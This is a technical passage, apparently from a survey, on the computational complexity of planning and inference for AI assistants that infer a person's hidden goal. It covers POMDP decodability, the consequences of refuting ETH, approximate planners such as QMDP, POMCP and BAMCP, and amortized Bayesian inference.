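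The resulting running time is quasipolynomial, which means that the exponent grows about as fast as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. This is much better than exponential but still impractical, since K^(log₂ K) is about 10³⁰ for a problem of size K = 1,000. The constants make it even less practical, because the proof guarantees that the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ⁴/2⁴⁰ per step, and with the kitchen's γ the window would have to be longer than 10¹⁴ steps. Actual beliefs probably converge much sooner.

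In November 2026, Dobson and colleagues replaced observability with a weaker condition that is easier to check. A decoder is a rule, possibly a random one, for guessing the hidden state from a single observation. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some decoder is right with probability at least ρ whatever the true state is. In the kitchen, the best decoder always guesses coffee after the woman grinds beans. It guesses tea 73% of the time after she fills the kettle, and soup 73% of the time after she chops onions. In both cases it otherwise guesses coffee. This decoder is right 58% of the time for each of the three goals.

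A linear programme finds the best decoder in polynomial time, whereas computing γ is NP-hard. Every γ-observable problem is at least γ²/9-decodable, though its actual decodability can be much higher. For the kitchen example, the bound is only about 1%.

Their planning algorithm rests on the following idea:

1. The planner runs the decoder on each observation. Mathematically, the result is the same as if an invisible coin came up heads with probability ρ/2 at each step, and the decoder's guess was certain to be right whenever it did.
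2. The probability of no heads in L steps is (1 − ρ/2)^L. The planner can neglect this possibility if L is about (2/ρ) log(4H²/ε), where ε is the error it will tolerate in the total reward.
3. If the planner knew when the last heads came up, it would know the state at that moment. It could then work out its current belief from what had happened since.
4. It does not know, so it keeps a probability for each of the L possible times, rounded to a grid, along with the last L actions and observations.

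Events from before the window affect only those L probabilities. The method therefore works even when the distant past never stops affecting the planner's belief, a case the proof for observable POMDPs does not cover.

The running times below are for a POMDP with S hidden states, A actions and O observations. C, C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants.

| Condition | What the planner stores | Planning time |
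|---|---|---|
| Small cover | The nearest belief on a list | Polynomial in the covering number |
| γ-observability | Recent actions and observations | About H (OA)^(C log(SH/ε) / γ⁴) |
| ρ-decodability | Recent actions and observations, and L probabilities | About (C₁AOSH/ε)^(C₂ log(C₃H/ε) / ρ) |

### One action against many

Dobson and colleagues do not discuss value learning, and the following bound is not in their paper, but it follows directly from their definition. Suppose that only the person's latest action reveals anything about θ. For each action she might take, the probabilities of the decoder's guesses add up to 1. Over all her actions, they add up to the number of actions. The decoder has to divide this total among the hypotheses, so at least one hypothesis gets no more than an equal share:

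ρ ≤ (number of human actions) / (number of hypotheses)

With 20 actions and 1,000 goals, ρ is at most 0.02. It is smaller still if her action also changes the world, because the POMDP's state must then include the action. If every action is possible under all 1,000 goals, seeing one rules out no goals, and ρ is 0.001. When there are more hypotheses than actions, some pairs of different beliefs predict exactly the same behaviour, so γ is zero and observability fails completely.

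For a task of 100 steps and a tolerated error of 1, ρ = 0.02 gives a window of 1,060 steps. The window is longer than the task, so the algorithm would store the entire history.

Planning can still be easy when ρ is low. Decodability is defined for a single observation, which makes sense if the hidden state may have changed since the last one. But when θ is fixed, evidence about it accumulates. Suppose that each of the 1,000 goals leads the person to choose at random among three of her 20 actions, with a different three for each goal (there are 1,140 possible sets of three). No decoder can guarantee a success rate above 1 in 150 from a single action, and the formula gives a window of over 3,000 steps. Yet an assistant that only watches will see all three actions after 5.5 steps on average, and will then know the goal for certain. If waiting does no lasting harm, the assistant can then solve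 an ordinary MDP, having lost only a few steps' reward.

Behaviour is rarely so tidy, but a similar calculation works for noisy choices. Define the overlap between two goals in a given state as

Σ √(P(a | s, θ) P(a | s, θ′))

where the sum is over the person's actions. The overlap is 1 if the two goals lead to identical behaviour and 0 if they never lead to the same action. For tea and coffee in the kitchen it is 0.92. Suppose that the overlap between any two of N goals is at most B in every state the person visits. After t actions, the probability that some wrong goal fits the record at least as well as the true one is at most N × Bᵗ. With B = 0.9, 110 actions bring this below 1% for 1,000 goals, and 175 actions do so for a million.

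Golowich and colleagues give an example where this reasoning fails. Any two hidden states produce clearly different observations, yet finding a plan with a small enough error is as hard as solving 3-SAT. Each clause corresponds to two hidden states with complementary observations. If the state switches between the two at random, the observations average out and carry no information about the clause. This cancellation cannot happen when θ is fixed.

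Watching the human first also has limits. An assistant may have to commit itself after seeing two or three human actions rather than a hundred, and some delays do permanent damage. With 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of features, many pairs of hypotheses differ only in one minor taste, so their overlap is close to 1 and telling them apart could take a very long time. The assistant may not need to tell them apart if the same help suits both, but it would still have to compute a posterior over all the hypotheses.

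### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Some of the lower bounds on planning and inference assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted independently in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm with no human input. Both companies' algorithms also count the satisfying assignments. For n variables, Brunner and colleagues give the running time as

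2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The exponent grows more slowly than n, which is enough to refute ETH, but faster than n^0.99 or any other fixed power of n below 1.

Running these algorithms will not make planning or inference faster. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated that even after several improvements, the new method beats the best older ones on general 3-SAT only when a problem has about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables. In November, Mazor and Pass followed with a simpler refutation, which *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites as "elementary".

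Most of the results that matter for value learning never depended on ETH.

| Result | Assumption behind it | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning for two agents with private observations has no polynomial-time algorithm | None | Stands |
| Planning around a hidden goal has no polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ PSPACE | Stands |
| Inference in Bayesian networks has no polynomial-time algorithm, exact or approximate | P ≠ NP | Stands |
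| No efficient learner can guarantee much over 63.2% of the optimum in repeated assistance games | RP ≠ NP | Stands |
| Planning in observable POMDPs takes quasipolynomial time | ETH | Loses its support, but a slightly weaker bound has another basis |
| Inference in Bayesian networks is efficient only when treewidth is small | ETH | Loses its support, but part of it has another basis |

Small treewidth is the best-known property that makes inference tractable. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) uses the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) to show that an algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks can be efficient only on those with small treewidth. *Conditional Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Probabilistic Inference* (Kwisthout and Bodlaender, 2009) had already derived a lower bound in terms of treewidth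 from a theorem by Marx. If ETH is false, inference might be easy for some family of networks with large treewidth.

A different assumption supports part of the conclusion. Suppose a person has k traits, each with n possible settings, and each setting stands for one vertex of a graph. For every pair of traits, the machine observes that an edge joins the two corresponding vertices. This evidence is possible only if the graph contains a clique, meaning k vertices that are all connected to each other. The standard assumption in this area, FPT ≠ W[1], is that no algorithm finds cliques in time F(k) × n^c, where c is a constant and F is any computable function. If that is right, no inference algorithm can run in time F(w) × n^c, where w is the treewidth, because the treewidth here is only k − 1.

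This is weaker than the 2010 result because it does not show that every family of networks with large treewidth is hard. Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022), in *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, more precisely classify the difficulty of inference by the number of variables. The refutation of ETH leaves the clique assumption open, and Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses that assumption to recover several treewidth bounds for graph problems.

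### Whether planning in observable POMDPs is still hard

Golowich and colleagues assumed ETH to show that their quasipolynomial algorithm is close to the best possible. Assuming only P ≠ NP would almost certainly not have been enough to show this. If planning in observable POMDPs were NP-hard, their algorithm would solve every problem in NP in quasipolynomial time, which few researchers think possible.

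Brunner and colleagues suggest replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. According to SH, no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length L in time 2^(L^(1 − ε)), for any fixed ε above 0. The new algorithms do not contradict SH. Brunner and colleagues prove that SH is equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT with the number of variables, n, in place of L, and that many bounds based on ETH still hold under SH with slightly smaller exponents.

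The size of Golowich and colleagues' reduction shows that theirs is one of them. The reduction converts a formula with n variables into a γ-observable POMDP whose size K is at most a constant times n⁷ e^(2√(γn)). Suppose that someone had a planning algorithm with running time K³. Applied to this POMDP, it would solve 3-SAT in time proportional to

n²¹ e^(6√(γn))

which is 2^O(√n). The same is true of any other fixed power of K. SH rules out such an algorithm, so if SH is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can plan near-optimally in every observable POMDP, even when γ is a constant such as 1/2. The October algorithms come nowhere near this speed. For a million variables, √n is 1,000, while n log log n / √(log n) is about 970,000 with logarithms to base 2.

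SH also rules out many algorithms that are slower than polynomial. An algorithm that runs in time K^((log K)^(1 − δ)), for any fixed δ between 0 and 1, would solve 3-SAT in time 2^O(n^(1 − δ/2)). The known algorithm's exponent is proportional to log K when γ is constant, so under SH it cannot be improved much. Every observable POMDP with constant γ is also decodable with constant ρ, so the same limit applies to Dobson and colleagues' problem.

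*Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether the 3-SAT version of SH is a reasonable assumption. The failure of ETH is a reason for caution. Majdoddin offers some evidence for SH by proving that one class of algorithms similar to Anthropic's cannot run in 2^(n^(1 − c)) time for any constant c above 0, though other kinds of algorithm might. Even if SH failed, polynomial-time planning would remain impossible as long as 3-SAT took longer than 2^O(√n).

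Neither version of the bound applies directly to a person with a fixed goal. In Golowich and colleagues' construction, the planner faces a long series of trials, each with a new hidden clause drawn at random, which is closer to assisting a user who keeps changing her mind. The observations show the true state a fraction γ of the time and a random state otherwise, so a planner that faced the same clause in every trial would soon identify it.

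## Approximate planning over beliefs

Practical planners do not guarantee an optimal plan for every problem. They differ mainly in how much they plan for future evidence. An assistant that ignores future evidence can decide quickly, and it often does nearly as well as one that considers it, because people reveal what they want as they act. It does badly when it must act to get the evidence, such as by asking a question.

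A small problem shows the difference. A woman wants either tea or coffee, with equal probability. The assistant can bring tea, bring coffee, wait or ask. It receives a reward of 1 for bringing the right drink and −1 for the wrong one, and bringing either ends the task. Waiting has a reward of 0 and reveals nothing, because she will sit reading until a drink arrives. Asking has a reward of −0.1 and always gets a true answer. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best plan is to ask and then bring the right drink, which is worth −0.1 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.85.

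### Suggesting the likeliest action

For helper-action problems, where the person can ignore a bad suggestion at no cost, Fern and colleagues give this rule:

1. Keep a list of the goals that are consistent with everything the person has done.
2. For each action, add up the prior probabilities of the listed goals that it fits, meaning those for which the person would accept it.
3. Suggest the action with the largest total.

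This is the one-step rule mentioned earlier. Although it ignores what the assistant might learn from a suggestion, its expected number of rejected suggestions never exceeds the entropy of the prior over goals.

The proof shows that each rejection removes at least half of the remaining probability. Suppose the listed goals have total prior probability m, and the suggested action fits goals with total probability A. If the person rejects the suggestion and does something else, only goals that her action fits and the suggestion does not can stay on the list. Their total is at most A, because the assistant suggested the action with the largest total, and at most m − A, because the suggestion fits none of them. A and m − A cannot both exceed m/2, so the new total is at most m/2.

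After n rejections, the listed goals therefore have a total probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. The true goal g never leaves the list, so P(g) is at most 2⁻ⁿ, and n is at most log₂(1/P(g)). Averaging over the goals gives

expected rejections ≤ Σ P(g) log₂(1/P(g))

The right-hand side is the entropy of the prior in bits, which is 3 for eight equally likely goals. Fern and colleagues also construct a problem with eight goals in which no assistant can expect fewer than 1.5 rejections, so a better rule could at best halve the bound in general.

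For 10⁴⁰⁰ equally likely goals, the bound is about 1,329 rejections. The Minecraft task has at least 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, but a bound of 1,329 would be useless for an assistant that suggested one block at a time, because the grid has only 1,100 cells. The bound becomes useful when the prior rules out most of the nonsensical designs. A prior equivalent to a billion equally likely designs would lower it to 30. The bound doesn't limit computing time, and step 2 still goes through every goal on the list.

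A wrong prior adds to the bound. If the true probabilities are P but the assistant uses P′, the expected number of rejections is at most the entropy of P plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ P′) = Σ P(g) log₂(P(g) / P′(g))

Suppose eight goals are equally likely, but the assistant assigns one of them a probability of 0.93 and each of the others 0.01. The divergence is 2.8, so the bound rises from 3 to 5.8. If the assistant assigns zero probability to a possible goal, the divergence is infinite and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

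The guarantee also depends on mistakes having no consequences. In the drinks problem, a wrong choice ends the task, and an assistant that simply brought the most likely drink would earn 0 on average.

### Acting on one sampled goal

Posterior sampling is another way to avoid planning for evidence. At the start of each episode, the assistant samples one hypothesis from its posterior, solves the MDP as if that hypothesis were true, and follows the resulting policy until the episode ends. Strens proposed the method in 2000, according to *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016). *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that once the assistant has a sample from the posterior, it needs to solve only one MDP per episode.

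An assistant that plans this way never acts only to gain information. Once it has drawn "tea", it plans as if she certainly wants tea. Under that assumption, asking would lower its reward by 0.1 with no benefit, so the optimal policy never asks. The same holds for "coffee". The assistant therefore brings a drink at random and earns 0 on average, when asking would have earned 0.85. In the earlier kitchen example, where the posterior was 0.39 for tea, 0.53 for coffee and 0.08 for soup, sampling a goal and fetching the matching item earns about −0.12 on average, which is worse than always fetching the coffee pot.

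Posterior sampling does better when the same unknown persists over many episodes. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) proves that the method's expected regret over T steps grows roughly as τS√(AT), where τ is the length of an episode and S and A are the numbers of states and actions, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. This result holds on average over the prior, and *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that nobody has proved a worst-case bound for the plain version of the method.

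The theorem covers learners that see the rewards they earn, so they can learn from a wrong guess. If the woman wants the same drink every morning and the assistant can see whether she is pleased, it learns which drink she wants after serving one. But the assistant learns nothing if she politely drinks whatever it brings, so it keeps guessing, even though one question on the first morning would have been enough.

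### Assuming that the uncertainty is about to vanish

QMDP, which Littman and colleagues introduced in 1995, uses the whole posterior. The assistant solves the MDP for each hypothesis and then scores each action by its average Q-value:

Q(b, a) = Σ b(θ) Q_θ(s, a)

Each Q_θ is the value of taking action a now and then acting optimally for θ. Averaging them amounts to assuming that the assistant will know θ from the next step onwards. Most of the computation happens before the assistant starts, and each decision then requires only a weighted average. On the 36-square grid world, where solving one MDP took about 54,000 operations, a processor that performs a billion operations a second could solve the MDPs for a thousand goals in about 0.05 seconds.

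QMDP handles waiting better than planning with the averaged reward function does. If the person's next move will reveal her goal, QMDP gives waiting its correct value. But it gives an action no credit for producing evidence about her goal, as the drinks problem shows.

| Action | Value under QMDP | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Bring either drink | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.85 |

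QMDP values waiting at 0.95 because it assumes that the assistant will know the right drink one step later. But the assistant learns nothing by waiting, so it faces the same decision with the same belief, waits forever, and earns nothing. Reducing the penalty for asking would not help, because QMDP assumes that waiting provides the same knowledge with no penalty. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) notes that QMDP's estimate is never below the best achievable value. This does not guarantee how much the assistant will earn.

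Robots can fail in the same way. Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee describe an underwater vehicle that can find its position only along the top and bottom edges of a map and must avoid rocks near its destination. Heuristics that assume full observability favour the direct route, but the best plan is to travel diagonally to an edge first.

Such methods often work better in assistance problems, since people tend to reveal their goals anyway. Fern and colleagues tested approximate versions of QMDP on 12 computer science graduate students. In one game, the students moved around a 49-square grid to collect things such as wood or food, while the assistant opened doors for them. The assistant cut the number of actions by 51% to 55%, depending on how it estimated the Q-values. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In a cooking game with eight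 recipes, the savings were 54% to 64%. These savings are measured against a person playing perfectly alone, so they may understate the benefit to ordinary players.

They also tested the method on 810 recorded requests to open or save files across 226 folders. A simulated user needed an average of 1.23 clicks with the method, compared with 1.37 with an earlier predictor.

None of these assistants could ask questions, but Fern and colleagues expected a small amount of look-ahead to be enough to handle questions. An assistant can search a few steps into the future, update its belief along each branch, and use QMDP only at the end. In the drinks problem, looking one or two steps ahead isn't enough. With two steps, the assistant still values waiting at 0.95³, or 0.857, slightly more than asking. With three, the value of waiting falls to 0.815, and the assistant asks. With a discount factor of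 0.99, it would need to look 11 steps ahead. Computation grows exponentially with depth, so whether a small amount of search is enough depends on the discount factor.

In simulations of the door-opening game, looking three steps ahead raised the savings from 54% to 62%, but it also raised the time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the cooking game, looking ahead made no significant difference. QMDP is therefore still useful when speed matters. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) uses QMDP for real-time driving because the sampled scenarios become independent after the first action, so a processor can solve them in parallel.

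### Planning at selected beliefs

Point-based methods do plan for future evidence. They represent each plan by an α-vector, which lists the reward the plan would earn under each hidden state. A plan's value at a belief is the average of its α-vector weighted by that belief, and the belief's value is the value of the best plan at that belief. In the drinks problem, where p is the probability that the woman wants tea, three α-vectors give the exact solution.

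| Plan | Reward if she wants tea | Reward if she wants coffee | Value at belief p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring tea | 1 | −1 | 2p − 1 |
| Bring coffee | −1 | 1 | 1 − 2p |
| Ask, then bring the right drink | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Asking is best when p is between 0.075 and 0.925. Outside that range, the assistant is confident enough to act at once. At p = 0.95, for instance, bringing tea is worth 0.9, but QMDP would still wait because it assigns waiting a value of 0.95.

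Exact planning builds the α-vectors backwards from the last step. For each action, it generates a vector for every way of assigning a follow-up plan to each observation, so V vectors can become |A| × V^|Z| vectors, where |A| and |Z| are the numbers of actions and observations. With four actions and five observations, 3 vectors can become 972 after one step and about 3 × 10¹⁵ after two. Many of these are useless, but identifying them takes time.

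Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, which first appeared in 2006, avoid this growth by keeping at most one α-vector for each belief on a chosen list. Their method, point-based value iteration (PBVI), alternates between improving the plans at those beliefs and adding new beliefs, usually ones that it reaches by simulating actions and observations. Each round of improvement takes polynomial time. If every belief lies within a distance δ of one on the list, the error is at most

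(R_max − R_min) δ / (1 − γ)²

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards for a single step.

For the drinks problem this is 800δ. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would take about 8,000 evenly spaced beliefs, even though there are only two hypotheses. But the list, like the covers earlier, only needs to include beliefs the assistant can reach. Here those are the even bet, certainty of tea and certainty of coffee, and listing all three gives δ = 0 and an exact plan.

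SARSOP, a later point-based method, concentrates on the beliefs that an optimal plan would reach, which are usually fewer still, but the optimal plan isn't known in advance. Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee cite a proof that near-optimal planning is NP-hard even when a short list would cover those beliefs, but takes polynomial time if the list is given. Their algorithm looks for the list by trial and error. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of the starting belief, explores where the gap between them is large, and discards actions that the bounds show to be inferior. If it stops early, the remaining gap limits how far the plan can fall short of optimal in that particular problem, which is more informative than a worst-case theorem.

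Point-based methods scale poorly with the number of hypotheses, because every α-vector needs an entry for each possible state. With 20 yes-or-no features and 36 visible positions, a single vector has about 38 million entries. These methods also usually plan before the assistant starts work. Fern and colleagues judged them too slow for an assistant that keeps revising its model of the user, since each revision would require a new plan.

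### Searching with sampled hypotheses

Monte Carlo search plans only for the situation the assistant is in, and it samples possible futures without enumerating them. According to *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025), the best current POMDP solvers are usually of this kind. Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, introduced the best-known version, POMCP, in 2010. It represents the belief by a collection of sampled hidden states, called particles, and works like this:

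1. Pick a particle at random and simulate the future as if it were true.
2. Choose actions that have done well after the same history in earlier simulations, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.
3. On reaching a new history, add it to the search tree and finish the simulation with a simple policy, such as random actions.
4. Update the average reward for each history and action along the way.
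5. When time runs out, take the action with the highest average.

Each simulation treats one hypothesis as true, as posterior sampling does, but POMCP averages rewards over all simulations with the same history. After waiting, the history is the same whether the particle was "tea" or "coffee", so bringing tea gives an average reward of 0. After asking, the two answers give different histories, and the search can learn to bring the right drink in each, so asking gets a higher estimated value.

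Silver and Veness prove that the averages converge to the optimal values if the belief is correct. But convergence can take a long time, because the estimated value of asking stays low until the search has found good actions to follow the answers. If the woman could want any of 1,000 drinks, trying every drink once after every answer would take a million simulations that begin with a question. At 200,000 simulations a second, that would take five seconds, but with a million drinks it would take about two months. Good guesses about which actions to try can shorten the search greatly.

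A fixed θ also causes particle depletion. After each real observation, POMCP keeps only the particles whose simulated observation matches it, then copies them to restore the number. Copies spread out again if the hidden state keeps changing, but copies of a fixed θ stay identical, so the number of distinct hypotheses can only fall. If the assistant starts with 10,000 different hypotheses and each human action is possible under a fifth of those remaining, fewer than one would survive six actions on average. If the 10,000 were drawn from a million equally likely hypotheses, there is also a 99% chance that the true one was never among them.

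Silver and Veness repair the collection by adding altered copies of existing particles. In their version of Pac-Man, they move one or two ghosts and accept the result if it agrees with the latest observation. Checking only the latest observation would be too weak for a fixed θ, because everything the person has done is evidence about it, so an altered hypothesis has to be weighed against the entire record.

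BAMCP, a relative of POMCP for unknown but unchanging environments, is a better remedy. As described in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012), it draws a new model from the current posterior at the start of each simulation and uses it throughout, so the search never applies Bayes' rule to simulated evidence. According to *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014), K simulations of T steps need K posterior samples and one belief update, whereas earlier methods needed about TK samples and many updates. For 10,000 simulations of 20 steps, that is 10,000 samples instead of about 200,000. BAMCP also generates each part of the sampled model only when a simulation needs it.

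With at most a second of planning per step, BAMCP earned an average of 32.7 in tests on a 10 × 10 grid, compared with 21.8 for the best of three other methods. Planning to gather evidence does not always help this much. In a simple problem with two loops, BAMCP earned 388 and an early version of posterior sampling earned 377.

BAMCP converges to the best plan even when its samples come from MCMC, the random-walk method used to compute posteriors over rewards. The original algorithm assumes known rewards and unknown transitions. When the goal is hidden, θ also affects the reward, but each simulation can draw one θ and use it for both transitions and rewards.

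### Planning with a fixed hidden goal

The reported sizes of solved problems can mislead because they usually count states rather than hypotheses. In Rock Sample, a standard test problem, a rover explores a grid to find out which rocks are valuable. The positions of the rover and the rocks are known, so the only unknown is a list of yes-or-no facts, which makes the problem much like assisting a person with a fixed θ. A version with 15 rocks on a 15 × 15 grid has 7,372,800 states, but only 32,768 (2¹⁵) hypotheses, since each hypothesis is counted once for each of the rover's 225 possible positions. The rocks are also independent, and each sensor reading concerns only one of them.

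PBVI handled about 1,000 states in 2006. The later results below show how quickly the numbers grew.

| Year | Method | Problem | States | Planning time | Unknown stays fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | SARSOP | Catching a target that runs away | 870 | 6 seconds in advance | No |
| 2008 | SARSOP | Following a person around at home | 5,408 | 16 minutes in advance | No |
| 2008 | SARSOP | Crossing a map with damaged bridges | 15,517 | 90 minutes in advance | Partly |
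| 2010 | POMCP | Rock Sample, 15 rocks | 7,372,800 | 1 second per action | Yes |
| 2010 | POMCP | Battleship | About 10¹⁸ | A few seconds at most per action | Yes |
| 2010 | POMCP | Pac-Man with limited senses | About 10⁵⁶ | A few seconds at most per action | No |

On Rock Sample with 11 rocks, POMCP matched SARSOP's performance with four seconds of planning per action, while SARSOP had about 1,000 seconds to plan in advance. In Battleship, POMCP sank all the ships over 25 moves sooner, on average, than a player who avoids impossible squares and otherwise fires at random. Nobody knows how close this is to optimal. The ships never move, and there are fewer than a trillion ways to place them, so here too there are fewer hypotheses than the number of states suggests.

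A planner can exploit the fact that only θ is hidden. With 36 visible squares and three goals, a general POMDP method works with beliefs over 108 states, which have 107 dimensions. But the assistant always knows the current square, so for each square it needs only a two-dimensional belief over the goals. Malik and colleagues point out that assistance games have this structure and that methods for problems with mixed observability use it. Point-based planning is therefore a good choice when θ has few possible values, the model of the person is settled, and a guarantee for the particular problem matters.

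For longer lists, BAMCP suits a fixed θ better than POMCP's particles do, because BAMCP uses the full record to draw new samples. QMDP is a reasonable substitute if the person's ordinary behaviour will soon reveal her goal and waiting does little harm. Posterior sampling suits an assistant that helps the same person many times and gets feedback without having to ask for it.

BAMCP needs thousands of fresh posterior samples for each decision. If θ consists of a hundred interacting features, drawing even one sample from the correct posterior can be as hard as the inference problems described earlier.

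## Training a network to do the inference in advance

Amortized inference does most of its computation before any real evidence arrives. A designer simulates many people with known goals and trains a neural network to map their actions to an approximate posterior over goals. Each later inference takes a single pass through the network. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) contrasts this with MCMC and variational inference, which start from scratch for every new set of data.

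Training a network is worthwhile only if the machine needs many posteriors. On the 144-state grid world, ValueWalk takes about 13 minutes to produce a thousand effective samples. If training the network to match it took a day, the network would save time after about 110 posteriors. An assistant that updates its belief after every human action could need that many in an afternoon.

### Why the network learns the posterior

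Training repeats these steps, often millions of times:

1. Draw a hypothesis θ from the prior.
2. Use the likelihood to simulate evidence D from a person with that θ.
3. Give D to the network, which outputs a distribution q(θ | D) over the hypotheses.
4. Compute the loss, −log₂ q(θ | D), for the θ that produced the evidence, and adjust the network's weights to reduce it.

The loss is small when the network gives the true hypothesis a high probability. Averaged over all the simulated pairs, it equals

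Σ P(D) [ H(D) + KL(P(θ | D) ‖ q(θ | D)) ]

where the sum is over all possible evidence. H(D) is the entropy of the true posterior, which the network cannot affect. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals the true posterior. The average loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the true posterior for every D that the simulator can produce.

In the kitchen example, the woman fills the kettle on about 400 of every 1,000 simulated mornings. She wants tea on 157 of those mornings, coffee on 211 and soup on 32. A network that outputs the correct posterior when she fills the kettle (0.39, 0.53 and 0.08) has an average loss of 1.31 bits on those mornings. If it ignores the kettle and repeats the prior, the loss is 1.58 bits. If it assigns coffee a probability of 0.90 and the others 0.05 each, the loss is 2.12 bits, so the training penalises overconfidence.

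The designer never computes the sum over hypotheses in Bayes' rule, because the frequency of each θ among simulations that produced the same data already approximates its posterior probability. For demonstrations, step 2 still requires solving an MDP for each θ, since a simulated person needs Q-values to choose her actions, but this is needed only during training.

With 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, the network can't output a probability for each, so it has to represent the distribution compactly. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) describes one option for continuous parameters, a normalizing flow, which turns random draws from a bell curve into draws from the approximate posterior.

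Some researchers use "amortized" in a narrower sense. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) extends AVRIL to learn from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops together, with a separate likelihood for each. The method is amortized because one network outputs the reward distribution for every state and action. But the network takes a state and an action as input, not a person's record, so learning a new person's reward function means training it again.

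### What can go wrong

The argument assumes that the network can represent the true posterior for every D, and that training finds the right weights. A network with limited capacity may have to give similar posteriors to records that should have different ones. Training also does little to correct errors on rare evidence, because the average loss weights each D by its probability. Suppose a pattern of behaviour appears in one simulation in a million. If the network's posterior for it is wrong by 10 bits, which can mean giving the true hypothesis a thousandth of its correct probability, the average loss rises by only 0.00001 bits.

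Training gives no weight to evidence that the simulator never produces. This is worse than simply having a wrong model. If real people are more erratic than the Boltzmann formula allows, an MCMC sampler and a well-trained network will both compute the posterior for the wrong model. But if a person does something unlike anything in the simulations, the sampler still computes the model's posterior, while the network's output could be almost anything. *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) notes that the performance of such networks depends on how well the training prior matches the task.

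When a problem is small enough to solve exactly, designers can check a network's output against the exact posteriors or train the network on them. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) takes the second approach. The goal is to choose environments in which an agent's behaviour will reveal the most about its hidden cognitive parameters, which requires computing posteriors for many possible environments. The network learns from exact posteriors on simulated data and then replaces the exact calculation. This method speeds up inference that was already feasible, but it can't supply training targets for problems that nobody can solve exactly.

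### Meta-learning as Bayesian inference

A network can learn to do Bayesian inference even if its training never reveals θ. In memory-based meta-learning, a network with memory trains on many short tasks, each with its own hidden θ, and predicts each observation from the earlier ones. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, show that this is the same calculation with the next observation x in place of θ. The best possible prediction is

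P(x | past) = Σ P(θ | past) P(x | θ, past)

To match it, the network has to behave as if it were weighting each hypothesis by its posterior probability.

Suppose each task is a coin with an unknown bias, and all biases are equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, the correct probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2). For seven heads in ten tosses, this is 2/3. There are 120 different sequences with seven heads in ten tosses, but they all lead to the same prediction, so the network needs to store only two counts. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses. Its memory states, when plotted, formed a lattice much like a table of the two counts.

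In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, games in which a player repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown average payoffs. They chose tasks for which they could compute the optimal behaviour exactly. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the optimal agents.

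To compare how the two kinds of agent work internally, Mikulik and colleagues trained another network to translate one agent's memory state into the other's, and checked whether the translated state produced the right output. Translating the trained network's states into the Bayesian agent's worked well, but the reverse translation was sometimes inaccurate. They suspect that the trained network's memory state retains unnecessary details. For example, a Bayesian agent reaches the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads. If the trained network reaches a different state after each sequence, the Bayesian state doesn't contain enough information to determine which of the two the translation should produce.

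In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had memory states that translated well into Bayesian ones, probably because a large random network preserves nearly all the information it receives. Being able to read a belief out of a network's memory is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that belief.

Later work builds some of the missing structure into the network. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher and colleagues, 2025) uses networks that ignore the order of the examples, because the true posterior does not depend on it.

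### Transformers trained on simulated data

Prior-data fitted networks, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022, apply the same method to whole data sets. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, takes a set of labelled examples and a new case, and outputs a probability distribution over the new case's label. It trains on simulated data sets, and its weights stay fixed when it receives real ones. According to *Causal Foundation Models* (2026), each round of training uses newly simulated data.

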